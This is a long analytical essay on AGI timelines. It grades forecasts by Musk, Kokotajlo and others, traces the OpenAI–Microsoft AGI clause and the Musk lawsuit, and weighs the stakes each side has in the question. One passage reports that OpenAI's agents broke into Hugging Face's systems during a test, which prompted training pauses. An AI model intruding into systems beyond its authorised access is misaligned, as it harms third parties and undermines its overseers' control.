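One right answer doesn't prove that a model understands tables, and LeCun's example was public by then, so later models' training data could have included it. His broader argument about world models doesn't depend on the example. But he chose it as something models could never learn from text, and that prediction failed almost at once.

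### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts had put it at 8.6%.

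AI Forecast Ledger counts the medal as its only hit and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had a bet on it with Paul Christiano. That credit is too generous, because both men thought a gold medal by 2025 was unlikely when they set out their odds. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is modest evidence that he understood the pace of AI better.

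One result can't show that the 8% forecast was wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The 2.3% forecast is harder to defend, because an event that unlikely should happen only about once in 43 tries.

Cotra's forecast of time horizons for 2026 was also too low. AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters again this year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. The forecaster abandoned the prediction five months before the deadline, though the case was ambiguous on closer inspection.

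### What 421 people expected of 2025

A better test is to ask many people the same questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results with the median answers of 421 people who forecast, around the end of 2024, what AI would do by the end of 2025. Most joined through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called AI Digest. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

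| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; skilled people score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

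While the survey was still open, OpenAI's model o3 beat the starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, reaching 24% and 71.7%, so people who answered later had a much easier question.

These forecasters were not sceptics, but their forecasts were too low more often than too high. Their programming forecast was too high, which may have been partly due to flaws in the test. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because it estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's later audit implied that at least 16% were. A model that hadn't seen the answers would therefore have had trouble scoring much above 84%, so the forecast of 88% was ambitious.

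The largest error was in revenue, which came in at nearly twice the forecast. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the gap. Even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and a threefold rise, which was at the high end of what people expected, the forecast would have been only $19.2 billion. In a personal review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one participant also found that forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

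Hinton, Altman and Amodei all expected AI to change work faster than it did, but customers were spending on it faster than even they had predicted. Their record therefore only partly fits the usual story that AI companies overpromise and customers stay away.

### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo became known as a forecaster for a 2021 blog post about the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. But he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, and both happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear.

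His next attempt, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number in the scenario, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the predicted pace. If the scenario allowed six months for an improvement that took 12, the pace was 50%.

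Overall, they estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events that the scenario places between January and December 2027 would happen between December 2027 and May 2029. The authors thought these events would take somewhat longer, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged the predictions. They averaged first within categories, such as revenue and computing power, and then across them. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and the authors reasonably didn't want one topic to dominate.

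The individual results vary a lot:

- **Programming tests:** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- **Time horizons:** The pace was 104% of what the authors' model had implied, but only 66% of what their published graph showed, because the graph contained an error. Readers saw the graph, so 66% is the fair grade.
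- **The race between companies:** The scenario gave the leader an advantage of three to nine months. The authors now put the real gap at zero to two.

The grade for AI's effect on research speed is the hardest to interpret. The authors decided that AI had helped less in early 2025 than they had thought at the time. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the beginning, so comparing the two showed almost no progress, even though they believed AI had become more helpful during the year. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, they explained that the low grade came mostly from revising the starting point, not from slow progress.

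They later put the overall pace nearer 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70 to 90%. METR's report on Anthropic then changed their minds again, because the 1.7-fold speed-up they derived from it would be ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, according to Lifland and colleagues. If METR is right, the forecasters best known for expecting fast progress had underestimated it. This comparison uses a single measure, though, and doesn't reassess the whole scenario.

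One wrong number can throw off a detailed model. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the writer Scott Alexander on an earlier forecast by Cotra, which was fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing power but much too slow because of one error. It assumed that better methods would make AI training 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% growth multiplies it by 243.

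### How fast does a deadline move?

Musk has since updated his prediction for 2025 several times. The first and third updates below come from *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), the second from NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026), and the last from *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), a Russian news report.

| When he said it | Claim | Deadline | Months away |
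|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | 20 |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11 to 23 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 |
| September 2026 | Better than people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 15 to 27 |

A slip rate measures how fast a deadline moves:

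slip rate = months the deadline moved later ÷ months between the two predictions

At a slip rate of 0 the deadline does not move, and at 1 it moves a year later every year and never arrives. Between 0 and 1 it arrives late, after a wait equal to the number of months remaining divided by (1 − slip rate).

In the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026, Musk's deadline moved back by 24 months, or about 0.86 months for every month that passed, so it came only 4 months closer. In August 2026 it was still 16 months away. If it kept slipping at the same rate, it would arrive after another 16 ÷ (4/28) = 112 months, at the end of 2035.

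In a related prediction in April 2024, Musk thought AI would probably exceed all humans combined in five years. In January 2026 he still put this five years away, so the predicted date had slipped 21 months in 21 months.

Marcus says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply. He thinks Musk simply pushed back the date, but the claim changed as well. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) lists coding, research, writing, legal work and design among the tasks covered by the August version, which leaves out physical work. The August version is stricter in one respect, because it requires AI to beat people at every digital task. The 0.86 is therefore a comparison of two somewhat different events.

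A predicted date for AGI can reasonably slip. If AGI depends on one missing discovery, and the chance of making it is the same every year, the median wait stays the same until someone makes it. An honest forecaster would then say "ten years" in 2026 and again in 2030. Musk can't use this defence, because he argued from a trend. In 2024 he said that the computing hardware for AI was growing at least tenfold a year, which would multiply it about 46 times by his deadline. If the hardware grew at that rate and AI still wasn't smarter than everyone, he had misjudged how much hardware that would take.

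Hassabis has moved the other way. In ten months, the midpoint of his range went from mid-2033 to the spring of 2029, which is about 50 months closer and a slip rate of −5. With 30 months to go, the same formula gives a wait of 30 ÷ 6 = 5 months, or AGI in March 2027, which Hassabis does not expect. A slip rate describes how someone's opinion has changed, and extending it into the future assumes the opinion will keep changing in the same way.

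Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. His dates got later during 2025, and in January 2026 Antena 3 reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on the Guardian, that he and his co-authors now expected AI to program on its own in the early 2030s. By August his median for the automated coder was November 2027, about two years earlier than at the start of the year.

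Part of that shift came from an easier requirement. In April the AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold cut removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. Because he disclosed the change, readers who disagree with it can add the six months back.

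### What does a bad record prove?

Predictions that something will happen for the first time by a given date keep failing until one succeeds. AGI would have a long list of failed predictions behind it whether it arrived in 2028 or 2128, so the length of the list is little evidence for either date. Every claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis failed for more than 160 years, which was a good reason to doubt a new one, but that record stopped mattering once several independent programs had checked Alpöge's proof.

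Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in this way before its date, so listeners must rely more on the forecaster's record to judge how much the forecast should change their minds. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two years, then hears a lab leader predict that it will. Suppose also that the leader would predict this 90% of the time if it were true.

| How often the leader would say it if it were false | Listener's new estimate |
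|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 50% |
| 80% | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.72) = 11% |

The first leader rarely raises false alarms and deserves a lot of attention. The second predicts AGI within two years almost regardless of the facts, so the listener learns almost nothing from the prediction and their estimate stays near 10%. A forecaster's bad record doesn't push that estimate towards zero. Musk's missed deadline is a reason to ignore his next date, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away. A sceptic who cites it still needs an argument about the technology.

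Shorter-term predictions can show whose forecasts deserve attention. Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting when AGI would arrive, partly because they got no feedback. Forecasters now get some every year, but it has not yet shown whether those who expect AGI sooner are better forecasters. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those scores have to do with AGI.

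Feedback also improves predictions about steady engineering more than predictions about discoveries. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem when nobody could predict the date of its solution. They guessed that it probably wouldn't be solved soon, and that guess held for 14 years.

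## What does each side stand to gain?

Most people who make public claims about AGI gain something if others believe them. Lab leaders and their suppliers have the most money at stake, but sceptics and pragmatists also have companies, careers and reputations that depend partly on how near AGI is.

### Money, staff and chips

Predictions of early AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on computing hardware and energy, as Barfield points out in *Startups and academics clash* (2025). Even a small change in investors' expectations can greatly increase a company's value. Suppose investors think a company will be worth $5 trillion if it reaches AGI first and $500 billion if it doesn't. If they give it a 10% chance, they should value it at 0.1 × $5 trillion + 0.9 × $0.5 trillion = $950 billion. At 20%, the figure is $1.4 trillion. A chief executive who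 moves investors from 10% to 20% therefore adds $450 billion to the company's value, even though they still think it is unlikely to reach AGI first.

In April, Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk’s Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026) reported that Altman's OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which had bought his company xAI for $250 billion in February, were both likely to go public in 2026. A prospectus is a better guide than a launch briefing to what a company thinks about AGI, because investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading.

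Short timelines also help with recruiting. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI futures at Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join the companies that invest in them. A company that thought AGI was thirty years off would have less to offer such people. But staff may therefore have believed AGI was near before they owned any shares, so their financial interest may not be why they believe it.

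Companies can also choose a definition that suits what they sell. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) calls the companies' definitions "political instruments" that draw attention to some abilities and postpone other problems. It reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. Her example was that Claude can program about as well as the company's top engineers, and programming tools are among Anthropic's most successful products. Chollet, a sceptic, similarly defines intelligence as the ability that his foundation's tests measure.

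Huang's motive is the easiest to see. His September post declaring that AGI had arrived also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and another 400,000. TechSpot took him to mean that these were about to come online, while TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* read it as a call to get them online. Both thought he sounded like he was trying to sell chips.

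### What a declaration of AGI would have changed

For almost seven years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave the term AGI legal force. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The next year, Microsoft got exclusive rights to OpenAI's models. OpenAI said this licence would expire once it achieved AGI (Fortune, 2024). Declaring that it had achieved AGI would therefore have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable technology from its largest backer.

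The 2019 contract became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. That wording may suit a mission statement, but it is a poor basis for deciding when a licence worth billions of dollars expires.

A later agreement, from 2023, apparently used a profit figure instead. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* explains that OpenAI capped returns for investors in its for-profit arm at 100 times what they put in. At that cap, Microsoft's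 first $1 billion would have earned $100 billion.

This test measures how well a business does, which can differ greatly from how capable its AI is. A company with a mediocre assistant might pass if it had a billion subscribers, while one whose system could do every desk job might fail if competitors offered the same thing and drove the price down to cost. Fletcher and Khan also ask whether the AI would have to create the profit itself or whether adding up a product's income and costs would be enough. In the second case, they argue, the clause would only set how long Microsoft could benefit, perhaps ten years judging by the revenue from its Copilot assistant.

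In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The table compares the terms OpenAI (2025) announced then with the latest known terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April.

| Question | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI? | OpenAI declares it, then the panel verifies it | Nobody |
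| How long can Microsoft use the models and products? | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Are Microsoft's rights exclusive? | Yes, until AGI | No |
| How long can Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential research methods? | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | The announcement doesn't mention them |
| How long does OpenAI share revenue with Microsoft? | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

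OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was taking in roughly $20 billion a year, so Microsoft's share came to about $4 billion a year if it applied to all of that revenue. The October terms therefore gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to hope that the panel would say no. Fletcher and Khan suspect that such a threshold may instead reward delay and vagueness about what the models can do. It is unclear which of these pressures was stronger, but either could have changed what the companies said about AGI without any change in the technology.

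In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the procedure were unchanged, but two months later they had dropped both. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce whether it has reached AGI.

The companies reopened the deal because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and that OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's own chips. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* concluded that extra computing power was clearly worth more to OpenAI than "whatever AGI meant".

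OpenAI gave up a clause that AGI would have made valuable, but that doesn't show it disbelieved its own predictions. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2026, OpenAI would have stopped sharing its revenue for the years 2027 to 2030. At the 2025 level of revenue, that would have saved about $16 billion. The saving would rise with revenue, but the new cap also limits what OpenAI now has to pay. Even a company that was certain of AGI by December could sensibly have given up the clause in return for Amazon's investment and the freedom to sell through any cloud.

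The change affects how to judge Brockman's "AGI era" remark, made about four months later. In the autumn of 2025, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel and put billions of dollars in dispute. By September 2026, a declaration had no effect on the contract and nobody had to check it. Brockman therefore had nothing to gain from Microsoft by saying that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he could say it far more freely.

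### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to use the clause against OpenAI in a lawsuit he filed in early 2024. He claimed in the complaint, which Reason quotes, that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. He relied partly on Microsoft researchers who had called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. This was weak support, since an incomplete version of AGI is not yet AGI.

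According to The Decoder, the contract let OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been achieved, and Musk considered the board unfit to do so. He asked instead for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence". Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* doubted that a court or jury could decide this, and noted that Google DeepMind's framework then rated the main language models no higher than "Emerging".

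Musk had already founded xAI, so a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have hurt a competitor by cutting Microsoft off from its models. He also used a low standard for AGI, which helped his case. Within weeks of filing the suit, he predicted that AI smarter than any one person would arrive around the end of 2025. That prediction is consistent with GPT-4 being AGI only if AGI need not be that smart.

By the trial in April 2026, Musk was asking for less. According to Observer, he wanted a ruling on whether OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, were *approaching* AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new terms as the trial began, which weakened his claim that the court should void their agreements. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk testified that, in the founders' early discussions, the for-profit arm was to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". If that was the plan, OpenAI's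 investors had a strong reason never to want AGI declared.

In May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The trial ended without reaching the merits, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, so the verdict gives no guidance on what counts as AGI. The article adds that the verdict cleared a major obstacle to OpenAI's share sale. The claim against Microsoft also failed, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but DW quotes the judge as saying that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

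A cloud company can profit from a laboratory's spending on AGI whether or not AGI arrives. Large investments in a laboratory are therefore weak evidence that the investors accept its timeline.

### Getting governments to listen

According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has said he uses some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take notice, a reason that has little to do with sales. An early date suits that purpose, because a minister who faces an election in three years has little reason to plan for 2045.

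Urgency can also backfire. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Barfield that talk of super-AI sets off an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. He thinks governments should prepare even if AGI comes much later than Altman and Amodei expect, just as they would make some plans if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. His programme studies AI futures, so it benefits when officials think the subject is important. So do AI safety groups and forecasters such as the AI Futures Project, whose work would get much less attention if everyone expected AGI in 2100.

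### What sceptics stand to gain

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised about $1 billion to develop world models as an alternative to large language models. If language models reach AGI first, much of the reason for funding a different approach disappears. LeCun therefore has a financial interest in saying the rest of the industry is taking the wrong approach, just as Altman has one in saying OpenAI is close to AGI. Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI is about 50 times as large as everything AMI Labs has raised, but a founder can care just as much about a smaller company.

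LeCun held his belief before he had the company. In February 2025, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, Barfield reports. Meta was spending heavily on such models, so the remark could not have helped its sales. He had been making similar arguments since at least 2022. This is good evidence that he means what he says, but not that he is right. He presumably also meant his claim that no language model would learn what happens to an object on a moving table, which proved false within about a year.

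Academics rarely have shares at stake, but the answer affects their research programmes. Few universities can afford to train the largest models. If AGI needs only more computing power, the companies will get there without them, but if it needs a new idea, that could come from a university. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever did. He worries far more about the harm existing systems do, such as discrimination. Research on those harms competes with research on AGI for grants and attention, so academics in both fields have an interest in how near AGI is judged to be.

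Public critics such as Marcus have reputations to protect. Someone who has spent years explaining why language models fall short would be embarrassed to announce that they no longer do, and might lose readers. Lab leaders face the same embarrassment when a date they predicted for AGI passes without it. Marcus has a bet with Brundage, but the $2,000 he would have to pay if he lost is small compared with the damage to his reputation.

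### What pragmatists stand to gain

Companies that sell present-day AI gain if customers stop waiting for AGI and judge products by what they do now. On Nvidia's August earnings call, Huang dismissed the AGI milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot. He said AI was already doing productive work at a profit, and more computing power would increase that profit. Eleven days later he declared that AGI had arrived. Both the pragmatist's argument and the lab leader's are good for chip sales, so his motive doesn't show which one he believes.

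Microsoft benefits from pragmatism because it can make money from steady sales of useful products without anyone settling what AGI is. Exame argues that the April terms also protect it from a symbolic declaration of AGI that could have undone years of investment. The company has a licence until 2032 and held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. If investors start to judge OpenAI by revenue, a missed AGI date would do it less damage.

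Researchers who say that AGI is the wrong goal also have something to gain. Fletcher and Khan, who work at a business school, see AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone a company can declare. That view makes their own subject, the social and commercial history of AI, more important to the question. Their argument may still be right, and readers can check much of it against the contracts the companies have announced.

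### What a motive can show

People who stand to gain from a prediction about AGI may still be right, so their interest is a reason to check the prediction rather than dismiss it. Nobody can confirm a predicted date before it arrives, but people can check much of what the prediction relies on, including test scores, field trials and the speaker's earlier forecasts.

Listening only to people without a stake in the answer doesn't help much. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no such stake, yet they had almost ruled out the gold medal that AI won at the 2025 mathematics olympiad. Amodei, who had a great deal to gain, overestimated how much code AI would write. People with a stake sometimes have information that nobody else has seen, and forecasters who know too little about the technology can be badly wrong even if they have nothing to gain.

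Statements and acts that go against the speaker's own interests are better evidence of what the speaker believes. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its training. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because of safety concerns. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

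These pauses delayed the companies, which earn nothing from a shelved model. But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other companies' systems can expect lawsuits and investigations, so pausing may have been cheaper than carrying on. The pauses also suggest that OpenAI was worried about controlling the models it already had. That worry is separate from how near AGI is, since a model can be dangerously good at hacking without being able to do most people's jobs.

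Amodei's September call to slow down would also set Anthropic back, though less than it first appears. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to take only the first on its own. The other two would slow its competitors too, so it would lose little ground to them, and an agreed slowdown could even help a leading company keep its lead.

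But self-interest doesn't neatly predict who agreed with him. Altman said he agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right", although xAI's models were not in the lead and a slowdown would make it harder to catch up. Zuckerberg, whose company was also behind, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Critics reply that alarm can be a form of advertising. Kersting thinks the companies have made large investments which "have to pay off", and he summarizes their message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". With such a warning, a company tells customers that its product is powerful and tells governments that they need its help. Companies could also support safety rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

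Musk's history gives some support to this suspicion. In 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he had disclosed that he had started his own AI company when he signed it. A pause would have held back OpenAI, which had GPT-4, far more than a new company with no comparable model. When Musk's lawyer argued in court that "we could all die" because of AI, the judge refused to let the jury hear such statements, partly because Musk had founded a for-profit AI company.

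Kersting's explanation fits warnings about a product that a company is selling much better than warnings about one it is withholding. He made his remarks in March 2025, before OpenAI had shelved a finished model. It is hard to see how a model that customers can't buy would pay off the investment in it, though the publicity might help OpenAI sell the next one.

Employees who speak out have less to gain from such publicity. Signing an open letter is only modest evidence of what they believe, because they can sign and keep their jobs and shares. Resigning usually means giving up more. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, he gave up company shares that he had not yet earned, NDTV reported. That is hard to explain as marketing and is strong evidence that he was sincere. But it is weak evidence of what his colleagues think, since the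 many who stayed had no reason to announce anything.

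## Is the date of AGI the wrong thing to ask about?

Pragmatists can accept every test score cited in this debate and still refuse to name a year for AGI. They give four reasons: the term has no agreed meaning, generality is a confused target, reaching AGI would cause no sudden change, and treating it as a goal distorts research. The reasons are independent, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

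### Can any observation settle the date?

Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about what AI systems can do won't by itself settle whether AGI has arrived. This argument is based on the idea of "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, which the philosopher W. B. Gallie described in 1956. Two people may know exactly how a country's government works and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about fair elections and the other about how widely people share power. Calling a country a democracy also praises it, so neither wants to give up the word.

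"Intelligence" has several of the same features: it is a word of praise, it has many parts, people revise it when they meet new cases, and rival users know that others mean something else by it. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a common example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition.

When Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, most people agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was partly the same argument.

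Aguilera Briones also tested a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support the claim only under definitions based on task performance. It did not support the claim under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI could replace workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another scorer might disagree about details, but the definitions plainly conflict.

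This is a good objection to asking "When will AGI arrive?" without defining AGI, but it doesn't apply to a question that includes a definition. Anyone can check whether a model has scored 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so a forecast of when that will happen can be right or wrong. Aguilera Briones judges definitions by whether independent evaluators could use them to reach a verdict, but accepts that forecasters would want different things from a definition, such as a close link to measurable trends.

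Defenders of the term can also reply that vague words still have clear cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but a man with none is bald and a man with 100,000 isn't. A chess program is clearly not AGI, and a system that did every mental task better than the best human specialist clearly would be. Most definitions share a core, which METR's *AGI* describes as matching or exceeding people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

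A forecaster could therefore give two dates, one for when a system first meets some serious definition of AGI and one for when a system meets them all. If she expects the first in 2028 and the second in 2041, she is predicting 13 years of disagreement about whether AGI has arrived. The comparison with baldness fails here because baldness has one scale, the number of hairs, whereas people disagree about which scale matters for AGI. A system can be far above human level on one scale and at zero on another, like an expert who can't remember anything from the day before.

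The choice of definition also gives somebody power. Aguilera Briones wants governments to record who wrote a definition, who profits from a "yes", who certifies it and who may change it. If a law applied to companies once they reached AGI, a company that had written the definition could influence when the law applied to it.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that AGI is a confused goal because human intelligence isn't general either. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. Programs that are not particularly hard to write play far better than he does, so they conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen looks good only next to other people. Evolution made humans good at seeing, moving and planning, and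 they don't notice what they can't do, such as finding their way by echo as bats do.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that people who say human intelligence isn't general are confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

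An 8 × 8 grid of black and white squares can form 2⁶⁴ pictures, or about 18 billion billion. If someone had to learn whether to call each picture "yes" or "no", and the answers followed no pattern, storing them would take one bit per picture, or about 2.3 million terabytes. That set of answers would be only one of 2^(2⁶⁴) possible ways to label the pictures.

The point is true, but nearly all of those labellings are noise that nobody needs to learn, and failing to learn them is a strange reason to call a mind narrow. Chess and echolocation are better examples because they are worth doing.

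### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search for the best solution to a problem by trying one option after another. For any two such methods, a₁ and a₂, it states:

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a problem, m is the number of tries, d is the sequence of results a method gets, and each sum runs over every possible f. So if every possible problem counts equally, neither method does better overall.

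Prediction works similarly. Suppose each of three days is either wet or dry, which gives eight possible sequences. One forecaster always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and another always predicts the opposite. Each is right in four of the eight. In most climates wet days tend to follow wet days, so the first forecaster does better, but only because her assumption happens to fit the weather.

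The theorem therefore shows that no method is best in every conceivable world. Goldfeder and colleagues use it against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. It fits even these definitions badly, because the best-known one, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, doesn't count all problems equally. It weights each environment by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description, so a method that looks for simple patterns can beat one that doesn't.

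Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The argument assumes that learning one task doesn't help with another. Suppose ten jobs all require the same 80 units of skill, such as reading and planning, and each needs 5 more units of its own. Ten specialists need 10 × 85 = 850 units in total, while one generalist needs 80 + 50 = 130. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that shared structure can help, but warn that unrelated tasks can also interfere with each other in training.

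None of this counts against the definitions that lab leaders and forecasters mostly use, under which AI must match people at the things people do. Those things are a limited set of related tasks, and humans already show that one kind of mind can learn them. Goldfeder and colleagues mainly object to the word "general" in these definitions. They answer the charge of quibbling by arguing that the word has led researchers to imitate people when they could aim higher. Perhaps it has, but the name doesn't change when AI will match people across mental work.

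Their better argument is that a specialized system will usually beat a general one built with the same resources. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well because DeepMind designed it for that job. But AGI has to match people, and it could do so while predicting protein shapes less well than AlphaFold. General-purpose models have also gone further than one would expect from this argument. GPT-6 Astra formats contracts and writes software, and it solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems.

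Goldfeder and colleagues answer that some broad models specialise internally by sending different requests to different parts of the network. But if that counts as specialisation, one system could both predict protein structures and fold laundry, a combination they advise against.

One proposed alternative to AGI as a goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to beat people at any task they can do, and learn useful tasks beyond human ability. Its proponents would measure it by how fast it learns, because a list of skills to test would never end.

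But "any task people can do" is also an endless list. Speed is an incomplete measure, because a system may need less practice than a person but cost far more, as Astra did on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The authors leave "useful" undefined, saying the choice makes little difference to their argument. SAI is also a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, so people who adopt it will presumably want to know when it will arrive.

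### What would happen the next day?

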